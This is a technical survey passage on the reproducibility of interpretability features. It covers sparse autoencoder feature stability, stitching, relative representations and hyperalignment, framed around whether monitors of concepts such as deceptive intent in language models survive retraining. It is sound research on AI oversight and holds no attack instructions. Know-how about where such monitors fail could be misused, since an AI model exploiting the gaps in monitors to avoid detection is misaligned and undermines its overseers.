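Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the output of the sixth block of neurons in Pythia-160M. Each had 32,768 features and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the initial weights differed. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched the same feature in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features met this criterion.

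Some of the unmatched features were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Given this description, a language model could predict fairly accurately where the feature was active (a score of 0.865 out of 1), but the feature's partner in the other dictionary had a similarity to it of only 0.10. On average, though, features that recurred in more seeds were easier to describe.

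With nine SAEs, about 35% of a dictionary's features appeared in none of the other eight. If every feature had the same 58% chance of being absent from each new run, independently across runs, only about 1% would be absent from all eight. Some features must therefore recur reliably while others almost never do. The share of unique features fell slowly as Paulo and Belrose added runs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

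Overlap fell when the dictionary was larger or more features could be active at once, and it rose with longer training. SAEs trained with the activity penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even at the same level of sparsity. Only 30% of the features in a 131,000-feature dictionary for Llama 3 8B also appeared in a dictionary trained from a second seed, but both the model and the dictionary were larger, so the low overlap could be due to either or both.

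### Stable and unstable features

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how often each individual feature comes back. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2's residual stream, with 16,384 features each and 64 active per token. All 96 saw the same activations in the same order. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a decoder vector with a cosine of at least 0.7:

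*p̂*ᵢ = (number of other SAEs with a match for feature *i*) / 95.

The average was about 0.75. This is much higher than 42%, but the two experiments used different models, parts of the network and dictionary sizes, and the 42% figure also required the encoders to match.

Most features reappeared in nearly all runs or in very few. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature *stable* if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and *unstable* if it reappears in at most 5%. In their comparison of SAE designs for this layer, 52% of the features were stable and 10% were unstable.

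Stable features were active on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. According to automatically written descriptions, typical unstable features respond to spelling, such as words that begin with "Tor", while stable ones more often respond to phrases, grammatical roles or topics. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones. Using only the descriptions, GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88% accuracy.

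To see how much each group matters, the researchers switched off randomly chosen features and measured how well the SAE reconstructed the activations. They removed four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features are less active. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction much more than removing unstable ones, which barely changed it. GPT-2's next-token loss followed the same pattern when they fed the damaged reconstruction back into the network.

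As with universal neurons, importance here is averaged over ordinary text, which undervalues rare concepts such as deceptive intent. Most of the unstable features the researchers describe are word fragments, which is mildly reassuring, but this doesn't show whether a rare, abstract concept would be stable or unstable.

The design of the SAE changed these proportions considerably. All the SAEs in the table have 16,384 features and were trained on activations from layer 7 of GPT-2. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of *k*.

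| SAE design | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with activity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

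Better reconstruction often comes with less stability, but not always. The larger JumpReLU setting explains as much variance as TopK with 80 active features and has about a third as many unstable features.

The effect of dictionary size is less regular than Paulo and Belrose suggested. In layer 4 of GPT-2, quadrupling the dictionary to 65,536 features reduced the share of unstable features from 21.9% to 8.8%. In layer 7 of Pythia-160M, the same change raised it from 6.2% to 46.8%. Longer training in the main GPT-2 setting lowered the unstable share until it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

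### Subspaces that repeat

Other dictionaries might lack an unstable feature because they don't cover its part of the activation space, or because they divide that part differently. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation.

They first measured the *effective rank* of each group's decoder vectors, which is roughly the number of dimensions the vectors fill. The effective rank is exp(−Σ *p*_*k* log *p*_*k*), where *p*_*k* = σ_*k*/Σσ and σ_*k* are the singular values of the matrix of decoder vectors. The stable features filled about 620 of the 768 dimensions, and the unstable ones filled between 450 and 500. They then found that the main directions of one dictionary's unstable features accounted for another dictionary's unstable features nearly as well as that dictionary's own main directions did. The unstable features therefore occupied nearly the same region across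 seeds, even though the individual vectors changed.

An artificial example shows how this can happen. Gerasimov and colleagues created 100 true features in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty could point in any direction, and the other 20 all lay in a single plane. They generated each activation by adding up eight features, then trained TopK SAEs from different seeds. The SAEs recovered the first 80 almost perfectly every time, but a feature from the plane reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time. Twenty directions spread around a plane are only 18 degrees apart on average, and many other sets of vectors can rebuild the points in that plane about as well. The SAEs therefore found the plane, but little in their training favored the original 20 directions. The researchers note that this example shows a possible cause of instability but doesn't prove that it explains every unstable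 feature in a real model.

A 450-dimensional subspace that repeats across seeds barely helps a fixed readout. If a concept's direction were random within that subspace, its cosine with a readout in the same subspace would typically be about 0.047, compared with 0.036 in the full space.

### From fifteen features to a million

Very small dictionaries can be highly repeatable. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) trained a 15-feature SAE to sort the sentences of a model's written reasoning into broad kinds of step. Across five seeds, 93.3% of features matched, with an average cosine of 0.886. The dictionary's small size may not fully explain this repeatability, because the input was the average activation over a whole sentence, which removes much of the detail that larger dictionaries have to represent. Fifteen categories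 are also unlikely to include the specific concept that a monitor needs.

At the other extreme, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, trained transcoders with up to a million features. Transcoders resemble SAEs but predict a block's output from its input. When the dictionary size of TopK transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B increased from about 32,000 features to a million, the number of features that recurred in a second seed rose only from 9,800 to 22,000, so the share fell from 30% to 2%.

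Many recurring features were near copies of single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a feature a *neuron feature* if its encoder and decoder both have a cosine above 0.7 with the same neuron. Neuron features made up 78% of the recurring features in the smallest dictionary and 48% in the largest. They note that 22,000 is close to 20,480, the number of neurons in the layer counting positive and negative activity separately. This is partly a coincidence, since half of the 22,000 are not neuron features.

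More than 22,000 features can recur in this network. A JumpReLU transcoder with only 262,000 features had 67,000 that recurred, of which at most 13,000 could be neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain the rest. All these counts come from one layer and two seeds.

Neuron features are stable across dictionary seeds because two transcoders trained on the same network can copy the same neuron. After the network is retrained from a different seed, that neuron is probably in a different position, and it may have no close counterpart. In GPT-2, only a few percent of neurons had close counterparts in other seeds. A feature can therefore be stable across dictionary seeds and still disappear when the network's seed changes.

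### When two dictionaries start from the same numbers

Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared trained features with their random starting values. In the TopK transcoders, neuron features bore almost no resemblance to their starting vectors. The encoders of the other features had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their starting vectors, and many were above 0.8. These other features differ between seeds partly because they still resemble their random starting vectors.

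If two dictionaries use the same seed, this similarity to the starting values can produce false matches. Suppose two features start as the same vector, each has a cosine of *c* with that vector after training, and their other changes are unrelated. The expected cosine between them is then *c*². With *c* = 0.85 this is 0.72, which passes the usual threshold even though training gave the two features nothing in common.

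Paulo and Belrose warned of this problem. They learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. Balagansky and colleagues had used that collection to match features between neighbouring layers, and Paulo and Belrose thought the success of this matching probably depended on the shared seed. They did not estimate how many of the matches were due to it.

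The error would be worse in a comparison of retrained networks. If both SAEs start from the same values, some features might match for that reason alone, and a developer might wrongly conclude that a readout would carry over from one network to the other. Using different seeds for the two SAEs avoids this.

### Dictionaries for different models

The experiments above compare dictionaries trained on one network. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) compares SAEs trained on different language models, such as Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M. These models differ in size or training as well as in random initialization, so their features are a harder case for matching than those of one network retrained from a new seed.

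Cosine similarity cannot be computed directly between decoder vectors from models of different widths, so Lan and colleagues paired features by activity. They ran the same text through both models and matched each feature to the feature in the other model with the most correlated activity. They discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces and similar tokens, pairs whose top five tokens had no keyword in common, and pairs in which several features matched the same partner. Usually, 10% to 30% of pairs remained.

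For those pairs, they asked whether the features were arranged similarly in the two models. They treated each decoder vector as a point and compared the two sets of points using the similarity indices SVCCA and RSA. Between a middle layer of Gemma-2 2B and one of Gemma-2 9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when they paired features at random. RSA was only 0.195, though still far above its random value of 0.0004. So the features in the two models line up well after the flexible linear map that SVCCA allows, but the distances between features, which RSA compares, agree only weakly.

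Groups of related features gave similar results. In one pair of Pythia layers, 24 features for emotions had an SVCCA of 0.83, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairs. In a pair of Gemma layers, however, features for countries did not score clearly higher than shuffled pairs.

The filters keep only features that already respond to similar words, so the result applies to a selected minority. However, the filters don't use the decoder vectors, so they don't guarantee the similar arrangement that Lan and colleagues found. The features that dropped out are harder to interpret. Some may be concepts that only one model has, but two SAEs trained on a single model also differ in many of their features.

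### One dictionary for several models

One can train a single dictionary on several models at once instead of matching separate dictionaries afterwards. *Crosscoders*, introduced in 2024, do this for two or more sets of activations. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) built a version for Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3, four models from different developers with about a billion weights each.

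The models share a numbered list of features, but each has its own encoder and decoder, so feature 500 has a different direction in each model. For the same stretch of text, the four encoders give four lists of feature values. The method scales these lists to equal norm, adds them up and keeps the 128 features with the largest totals. Each model then rebuilds its activation from those 128 features. Half of the time, the selection uses only one randomly chosen model's values, so that each model learns to work without the others. Another term in the loss trains each model's decoder to rebuild that model's activation from the other models' feature values.

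The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate SAEs did. The activity of its features correlated 1.8 times as strongly across models as the activity of features matched after training separate SAEs.

The training objective could have produced that agreement, since it rewards the models for selecting the same features and giving them compatible values. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that the objective optimises two of their three tests of sharing. In their results for SPARC, an earlier shared dictionary, part of the agreement came from selecting features jointly. SPARC had the highest correlations when all four models selected features together, but fell behind SharedSAE when each model selected alone.

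The third test concerns meaning, which the objective does not optimise directly. The researchers generated a description for each shared feature and scored how well it fitted in each model. Features with clear descriptions in one model tended to have them in the others (correlation above 0.9). But when each feature received a single label, only about 11% of feature-and-model pairs had a clear description, roughly the same as for the best separate SAE.

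In a stricter test, the researchers trained a dictionary on three models, froze it, and then fitted only an encoder, a decoder and offsets for a fourth. On average, the added model reached 97.9% of the reconstruction quality of its own SAE, and its feature activity correlated with that of the original three as strongly as if all four had been trained together. Hunyuan-1.8B, from a developer outside the original group, matched the reconstruction quality of its own SAE.

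The new model's encoder still learns to follow the earlier models' selections, so this result does not show that it would have found the same features by itself. But the encoder is a linear map followed by a simple cutoff, so it can't create information that the model lacks. The result is therefore good evidence that each model contains the information in the shared features in an accessible form.

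The joint objective therefore seems to find information the models share but impose a common way of dividing it into features. This reduces reconstruction accuracy only slightly because, as the single-network experiments showed, many different dictionaries rebuild one network's activations about equally well, so training can choose one that also suits the other models. The models may still use the shared features differently. Across pairs of models, scores for what activates a feature correlated at 0.52, and scores for its effect on the output correlated at 0.48.

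### Whether the network or the tool is unstable

When two SAEs trained on the same network learn different features, the immediate cause must be the SAEs. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the SAE loss function, which has many local optima. The amount of disagreement also depends on the SAE's design, since JumpReLU SAEs have fewer unstable features than TopK SAEs for the same variance explained. Some TopK features stay close to their random starting values, which also suggests that the disagreement comes from the SAEs.

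The network still influences which features are stable. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features vanished, so stability depends on structure the network learns in training. Automatic descriptions did not reveal this difference, and many features of the random network had high scores. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's study, the neuron features accounted for almost all of the transcoder's match to the real block in how small input changes affect the output. The unstable regions are also a property of the network, because they are nearly the same for every seed.

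Most likely, the network determines some features clearly enough that almost any SAE finds them, while other parts of its activation space can be divided into features in several equally good ways, and the SAE's seed determines which division it learns. If so, a feature that appears with only some seeds is weak evidence that the network represents the corresponding concept as a separate unit, though the network may still contain the information.

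The match rate within one network is therefore the upper limit for any comparison between retrained networks. If only 42% of features match within one network, a rate of 40% between two networks, after a suitable alignment, would mean that changing the network's seed had caused almost no additional mismatch.

### Making dictionaries more repeatable

The most successful fix combines several SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the decoder vectors of independently trained SAEs, removed near duplicates and kept the 16,384 features that recurred most often. They initialized a new SAE with these features and trained it briefly, on about 2 million tokens. The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features. On benchmarks, its features were slightly easier to describe (0.850 against 0.818) but performed somewhat worse in two tests of removing or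 altering a chosen concept.

During the brief training, some of the pooled features drifted towards directions that recur less often. Such directions must therefore help with reconstruction, so a dictionary limited to the most repeatable features might lose information.

Archetypal SAEs, which Fel and colleagues proposed in 2025 for image models, tie each dictionary entry to representative points in the training data, so the random start has less influence. Gerasimov and colleagues tried the method on GPT-2 but could not get competitive reconstructions. They also changed the loss to give more weight to directions in which activations vary little, which reduced instability but made reconstruction much worse.

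Researchers can also choose the starting values deliberately. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started each transcoder encoder along a neuron's direction, training reached the same loss sooner, and the share of features whose encoders resembled a neuron rose from 11% to 92%. Starting this way makes the dictionary easier to relate to the network, but it ties the features to neurons that a new network seed would rearrange. Pooled and archetypal dictionaries have the same limitation because both depend on the activations of one trained network. A retrained network would need a new dictionary or a map back to the old one.

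## Stitching, relative representations and hyperalignment

If two networks hold the same information in different coordinates, a map between the coordinates should let one network use the other's activations. Researchers test this by *stitching*, which joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another. Neuroscientists run a similar test on people with *hyperalignment*, rotating each person's brain responses into a common space. *Relative representations* avoid fitting a map by describing each input by its similarity to a set of reference inputs.

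### Joining two half-networks

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015. One freezes the early layers of network A and the late layers of network B, then trains a small *stitching layer* *s* between them. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, measure the cost of the swap with the *stitching penalty*,

min over *s* of *L*(B_late ∘ *s* ∘ A_early) − *L*(B),

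where *L* is the error on a task and ∘ means feeding the output of one part into the next. A penalty of zero means that A's early layers serve B's late layers as well as B's own early layers do. The stitching layer has to be simple, usually linear, because a more powerful one could learn the task by itself.

Without a stitching layer, the swap fails badly. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, fed activations from one CIFAR-10 classifier directly into another, B, that had started from different weights. They measured the cross-entropy between the joined network's predictions and B's own, where lower values mean a closer match. Averaged over layers, it was 6.99 for a ten-layer network and 4.69 for a ResNet. Assigning equal probability to all ten categories would score 2.30, so the joined networks did much worse than uninformed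 guessing. B's late layers are in effect a large readout fitted to B, and they perform this poorly on a retrained network without an adjustment for the change of coordinates.

A linear stitching layer restores most of the accuracy. Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of CIFAR-10 classifiers from different initial weights, using several ResNets, a small convolutional network and a vision transformer. They joined each pair at many depths, and the error rose by at most about 3 percentage points. Networks trained on non-overlapping sets of pictures gave a similar result. Bansal and colleagues call this property *stitching connectivity* and conjecture that it holds for almost any two networks trained in the ordinary way on the same kind of data.

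Csiszárik and colleagues found much the same. Their stitched ResNets came close to B's accuracy at most layers, and wider networks did better. The lowest accuracy, 80% of B's, came from stitching just after the first convolutional layer, which is surprising because early layers are usually the most alike across seeds. But a stitching layer can get stuck in a poor solution during training, so the measured accuracy is only a lower limit on how well the two halves could work together.

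Joining the early layers of an untrained network to the later layers of a trained one serves as a control. The penalty was high when the join came late in the network but low when it came early, so a low penalty at an early layer is weak evidence that two networks have learned the same thing there.

### How stitching differs from CKA

A stitching layer can discard whatever B does not need. For example, adding 1,000 random coordinates to a layer lowers its CKA with the original layer, but a stitching layer can ignore them. Bansal and colleagues compared a network trained on labelled pictures with one that had learned most of its layers without labels. CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, while the stitching penalty never exceeded 3%. Csiszárik and colleagues stitched a network to itself with a layer they trained to lower CKA. CKA fell below 0.7 with almost no loss of accuracy.

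*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) connects the two measures by bounding the error after stitching in terms of kernel alignment, the quantity behind CKA. The bound limits the error when alignment is high, but the error can still be low when alignment is low, as in these experiments.

The result of stitching also depends on which network supplies the early layers. Early layers trained on 25,000 pictures improved a network whose other layers were trained on only 10,000. Early layers from a wide network improved a narrow one, but not the reverse. If language models behave similarly, a readout built on an older model might still work with a better successor, provided someone fits a map between the two models.

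### When the stitching layer does too much

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, joined layers at different depths. They trained sixteen small ResNets and, for every ordered pair, connected each block of the first network to each block of the second. Late layers of one network could feed much earlier layers of another, often with accuracy near 90%, even though a late layer has presumably lost much of the fine visual detail that an early layer normally passes on. Hernandez and colleagues had expected good results only between blocks at similar depths.

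Hernandez and colleagues suspected that the stitching layer was "hacking" B by producing activations that B never normally receives but that still lead to the right answer. To check, they trained other stitching layers to imitate B's normal activations. The ordinary stitching layers usually produced activations further from the normal ones than these layers did, but the difference was smaller and less consistent than they had predicted. They could not rule out the simpler explanation that the late layers still contain the category, which is all B needs.

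Stitching can succeed even when the two halves encode no common information about the pictures. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) trained one network to recognise plain patches of colour and another to recognise grey handwritten digits. They joined the colour network's early layers to the digit network's late layers with a stitching layer, which they trained and tested on colour patches, assigning each colour a digit label. The joined network was 100% accurate, compared with 99% for the intact digit network on digits.

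They then replaced the early layers' output with artificial activations, scattered around a randomly chosen point for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. When they fed these through a stitching layer into the first or second block of an ImageNet classifier, accuracy was below 5%. From the third block onwards, it was between 97% and 100%, compared with 76% for the intact network on real photographs.

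This is possible because a linear map in *d* dimensions can send any *d* linearly independent points to any *d* targets. If A's activations form a tight cluster for each category, a linear layer can often move each cluster to a place where B gives the desired answer, whatever A used to form the clusters. Smith and colleagues also joined a digit classifier to itself and trained the stitching layer so that every 7 was classified as an 8, every 8 as a 9, and so on. At later layers, this worked about as well as the intact network.

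The noise and colour-patch experiments are extreme, because they train the stitching layer on a task that B never learned. But Smith and colleagues got a similar result under the usual conditions. They joined a network that classified by background colour to one that classified by digit shape, using pictures where either cue gave the answer. The joined network did better than the shape network alone. Good stitching at the late layers of a classifier may therefore show little more than that A separates the categories, which A's accuracy already shows.

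### Matching activations instead of answers

One remedy is to fit the stitching layer without using the task. In *direct matching*, researchers run the same inputs through both networks and choose the linear map that brings A's activations closest to B's. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution, and it needs no labels. Balogh and Jelasity fitted such maps from only 100 images. Their vision transformer divides each image into 64 patches and adds one summary token, and the same map applies at every position, so 100 images give 6,500 pairs of activation vectors. Each vector has 192 numbers.

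One test compared direct matching with task-trained stitching by joining each network to itself, where each layer should match itself better than any other layer. Direct matching identified the right layer every time. Stitching layers trained on the task did so in 64% of cases for a ResNet and 24% for the transformer. These stitching layers started from the direct match, so training on the task moved them away from the right answer.

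Balogh and Jelasity also trained detectors to distinguish B's normal activations from abnormal ones. In most cases, they completely separated the activations produced by task-trained stitching layers from normal ones. This is better evidence for the hacking explanation than Hernandez and colleagues had. Directly matched activations looked normal wherever the joined network was accurate.

A stitching layer trained on the task only has to preserve what B needs for its answers, and it may scramble everything else. A monitor that reads some other concept from the same activations could then fail even while the joined network answers correctly. Direct matching aims to reproduce the whole activation, so it is a safer way to move a readout between networks.

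The weakness of direct matching is that, like CKA, it gives most weight to directions in which activations vary widely. Csiszárik and colleagues found that it worked fairly well at many layers but made accuracy collapse at several others, apparently because small errors fell in directions that B depended on. It also distinguishes poorly between a transformer's layers. When Balogh and Jelasity compared networks from different seeds, the layer with the smallest error after matching was the corresponding one in 92.5% of cases for ResNets but only 25% for transformers.

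### Testing what the networks ignore

Even stitching by directly matching activations can miss a difference in the cues that two networks use. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) trained a network on pictures with an added coloured pixel that gave away each picture's category, and the network relied on the pixel. They then stitched it to an ordinary classifier, using pictures that contained both the pixel and the usual objects. Direct matching still rated the deep layers as highly similar, because both networks sort those pictures into the same groups.

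Their alternative, *invariance-aware stitching*, tests whether two networks are insensitive to the same details. For each training picture, they start from random noise and adjust it until A's early layers respond almost exactly as they do to the original. They then fit the stitching layer so that the joined network reproduces B's responses to these artificial pictures, and test it on real ones. If the two networks are insensitive to the same details, B should respond to an artificial picture much as it does to the original, so the stitching layer learns the right correspondence. But if A responds only to the pixel, an artificial picture has to match the original in little more than that pixel's colour. It then contains no object for B to recognise, so B's response to it is no use for fitting the stitching layer.

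Under this test, agreement between the pixel network and the ordinary classifier quickly fell to chance. Agreement between two ordinary networks with different seeds stayed higher, but it fell more than when a network was stitched to itself. Different seeds therefore seem to make networks ignore somewhat different details, a difference that ordinary stitching had largely hidden. Agreement was highest between networks trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to their inputs. Such training may reduce the seed's influence on what a network ignores.

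Athanasiadis and colleagues studied only image classifiers, and they point out that nobody has an independent measure of true similarity to check the test against. The test is deliberately demanding. Two networks might fail it because they respond differently to strange images unlike any they would receive in use, even if one fitted readout would work on both for ordinary inputs.

### Using examples as coordinates

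In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) first trained a network several times on handwritten digits to compress each picture into two numbers and then rebuild it. When they plotted the compressed pictures, the plots from different runs looked like rotated or reflected copies of one another. The distances between pictures stayed nearly the same from run to run, even though the coordinates changed.

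They therefore describe each input by its similarity to a fixed set of reference inputs, called *anchors*. If **h** is a network's activation for the input and **a**₁, …, **a**ₖ are its activations for the anchors, the relative representation is the list

**r** = (cos(**h**, **a**₁), …, cos(**h**, **a**ₖ)).

If a second network's activations are those of the first rotated by *Q*, the rotation cancels:

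cos(*Q***h**, *Q***a**) = (*Q***h**)ᵀ(*Q***a**) / (‖*Q***h**‖ ‖*Q***a**‖)
= **h**ᵀ*Q*ᵀ*Q***a** / (‖**h**‖ ‖**a**‖) = cos(**h**, **a**).

A change of overall scale cancels too, because it multiplies the top and bottom by the same amount.

In an early test, Moschella and colleagues compared FastText and Word2Vec, two collections of English word vectors. The vectors for the same word had an average cosine of 0.01 across the two collections, which is close to the worst case for a fixed readout. With 300 random words as anchors, the cosine between relative representations rose to 0.86. A word's closest match in the other collection was usually the word itself, so the high cosine did not arise simply because all the relative representations were alike.

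Relative representations can also join networks without a stitching layer, as long as the late layers were trained to take them as input. Accuracy usually drops only slightly. The largest drop in one set of comparisons was on CIFAR-100, from 68.9 to 66.7. Moschella and colleagues also trained image autoencoders from five seeds and connected the encoder of one to the decoder of another. With ordinary activations, the average reconstruction error rose from 1.58 to 100.56. With relative representations, it rose from 2.78 to 8.16. The error still roughly tripled, so the angles differ somewhat even between seeds.

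### Where relative representations fail

A shift or an uneven stretch can change the cosine between two activations. The activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0, but if a second network adds 1 to every coordinate, they become (2, 1) and (1, 2), with a cosine of 0.8. In the earlier four-input example, the activations (1, 1) and (1, −1) also have a cosine of 0, but making the second neuron's values ten times as large changes it to −0.98. Subtracting the average activation removes a shift, and many networks include a step that does something similar. Removing an uneven stretch requires fitting a transformation.

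Differences between architectures are harder to remove than differences between seeds. Moschella and colleagues trained a classifier on relative representations from one vision transformer, and it scored 78.9 on ImageNet. Without retraining, it scored 44.7 and 48.3 on representations from two related transformers, and 30.8 on those from RexNet, which has a different kind of architecture. Ordinary activations did far worse, scoring close to zero wherever their dimensions were compatible enough to test, but a monitor that lost half its accuracy after a change of model would still be of little use.

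Moschella and colleagues suggest that too few anchors may cause some of the losses. If there are fewer anchors than dimensions, some directions are perpendicular to every anchor, and moving **h** along them changes its cosines with the anchors only by changing its length. RexNet has more dimensions than there were anchors, and on CIFAR-100 the losses were greatest for classifiers trained on it. However, switching to relative representations lowered those classifiers' scores on RexNet's own activations by only about two points. The anchors had kept most of the information, so the angles probably differ between the networks.

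The anchors don't have to be identical inputs. Moschella and colleagues used reviews and their translations as anchors for four language models, each trained on a different language. A classifier trained to tell good ratings from bad in English reviews scored 90.1 in English, 82.8 in Spanish, 78.5 in French and 65.7 in Japanese. With ordinary activations, its scores in the other three languages were between 44 and 54. Parallel sentences from Wikipedia worked nearly as well as translated reviews for Spanish and slightly better for Japanese, so the anchors can come from a different kind of text as long as someone knows which inputs correspond.

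### Rotating people's brain responses

Hyperalignment applies direct matching to brains, but it restricts the map to a rotation. Several people watch the same film in a scanner. The responses of person *i* fill a table *X*ᵢ, with a row for each moment of the film and a column for each small block of tissue. The aim is to find a rotation *Q*ᵢ for each person, and a common table *M*, that make

Σ ‖*X*ᵢ*Q*ᵢ − *M*‖²

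as small as possible. One way is to start with one person's table as *M*, rotate everybody else's to fit it, replace *M* with the average of the rotated tables, and repeat.

Finding each rotation is the Procrustes problem from the section on similarity indices. One factors the product of the two tables, *X*ᵢᵀ*M*, as *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, where *U* and *V* are rotations (possibly with reflections) and Σ only stretches the axes. The best *Q*ᵢ is *UV*ᵀ, the same product without the stretch.

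Restricting the map to a rotation guards against the kind of false match that Smith and colleagues found. Brain studies often record many more blocks of tissue than moments, so an unrestricted linear map could usually turn one person's table into any other, even a random one. A rotation does not change *X*ᵢ*X*ᵢᵀ, the table of similarities between moments, so a person's responses fit the common table closely only if their geometry is already similar. The map could still fit some of the noise in the recordings, so a fair test uses one part of the film to find the rotations and another for decoding.

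The classifier in the film experiment by Haxby and colleagues is trained on other viewers' responses, so for a new viewer it works much like a fixed readout. Mapping everyone's responses into the common space made it nearly fourteen times as accurate as matching brains by anatomy did. It was still wrong about six times out of seven. The errors could come from noisy scans, an imperfect map or real differences in how the viewers responded.

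Rotations also work fairly well for artificial networks. In the later layers of Csiszárik and colleagues' image classifiers, joining networks with a rotation gave the same accuracy as joining them with an unrestricted linear map. So most of the difference between networks that matters in those layers seems to be a rotation, as it was in the small network in the section on single neurons. Csiszárik and colleagues do not report the same result for the early layers.

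### The need for shared stimuli

The methods differ in what they fit and in how much they need to know about the two systems.

| Method | What the systems must share | What researchers fit | Data used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stitching trained on a task | A task, with labels or B's own answers | A linear layer, trained through B's late layers | The task's training set (50,000 pictures for CIFAR-10) |
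| Stitching by direct matching | Inputs, without labels | A linear map or a rotation | 100 pictures in Balogh and Jelasity's tests |
| Relative representations | Anchors, or pairs of anchors that correspond | No map, but the late layers must learn to use similarities | 300 anchors for the word vectors |
| Hyperalignment | Stimuli such as a film | One rotation for each person | Each person's responses to the same film |

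In every case, the new system has to respond to known stimuli after it has learned. This is easy with an artificial network, since developers can run the same text through each new model. They could then use the map to transfer an individual probe to the new model. As with matching neurons, though, the map comes too late for a reward function.

The shared stimuli also have to involve the relevant concept. If the responses to them vary along only *k* of a layer's *p* dimensions, any rotation within the other *p* − *k* dimensions fits the data equally well, so the map is arbitrary there. A map fitted on encyclopaedia articles might therefore misplace a direction for deceptive intent. Adding stories about liars would help locate the concept of deception. To locate a network's own intention to deceive, developers would need situations in which both networks form that intention, and it would be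 hard to confirm that they had found any.

Relative representations come closest to a readout that developers could write in advance. Suppose a readout gives the similarity to anchor *j* a weight of *c*ⱼ. Its score for an activation **h** is

Σ *c*ⱼ cos(**h**, **a**ⱼ) = (**h**/‖**h**‖) · Σ *c*ⱼ**a**ⱼ/‖**a**ⱼ‖.

The weights *c*ⱼ can be the same for every network, while the direction on the right comes from each network's own responses to the anchors. Before training begins, a developer could choose positive weights for pictures of trees and negative weights for other pictures. At first, the score would mostly reflect how closely a picture's pixels resemble those of the tree pictures. It would measure the concept only if training led the network to group trees together. The developer would also have to keep rerunning the anchors as training changed the network.

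The genome has no obvious way to store such a set of pictures. In Byrnes's proposal, innate reactions could serve a similar purpose by marking moments when a relevant concept is probably active. Training a readout for one concept from many such moments requires much less than aligning one person's whole cortex with another's.

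## Moving probes and steering vectors from one network to another

*Polymorphism Is Rotation*, a 2026 preprint by the independent researcher Jordan McCann, reports a direct test of fixed readouts on retrained networks. It has not been peer reviewed. McCann trained an SAE on one network and ran it unchanged on the activations of the others. Each encoder vector in an SAE is a linear readout, so this tested thousands of readouts at once.

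### One dictionary, nine networks

The networks were nine retrained copies of Pythia-70m, which has six layers and a residual stream of 512 dimensions. McCann scored the SAE's reconstructions by *explained variance*, which is 1 minus the ratio of the squared error to the variance of the activations. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, always guessing the average activation scores 0, and a negative score is worse than that constant guess. Across seven points in the network, the SAE's average score on the other copies ranged from 0.75 down to −2.11, and it was negative everywhere from the output of the third layer onward.

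McCann then ran ordinary text through both networks, fitted one rotation to the paired activations, and rotated the new network's activations before giving them to the same SAE. The scores rose to between 0.85 and 0.99.

The size of the fitted rotation *R* shows how far apart the coordinates were. Its squared distance from the identity matrix *I* (which leaves everything in place) is

‖*R* − *I*‖² = 2*d* − 2 tr(*R*),

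where *d* is the number of dimensions and tr(*R*) is the sum of the diagonal entries. Dividing tr(*R*) by *d* gives the average cosine between a direction and its rotated counterpart, over any full set of perpendicular directions. McCann measured an average distance of 31.99, which makes the average cosine 0.0006. This is essentially the worst case for a fixed readout.

McCann also found that the eigenvalues of these rotations were indistinguishable from those of random rotations. That test can miss some kinds of order, because a matrix that shifts every coordinate by one place also has evenly spread eigenvalues. But the fitted rotations were no closer to a reordering of the coordinates than random rotations are. Some order may remain, since de Varda and colleagues found that the original axes match slightly better across seeds than rotated axes do.

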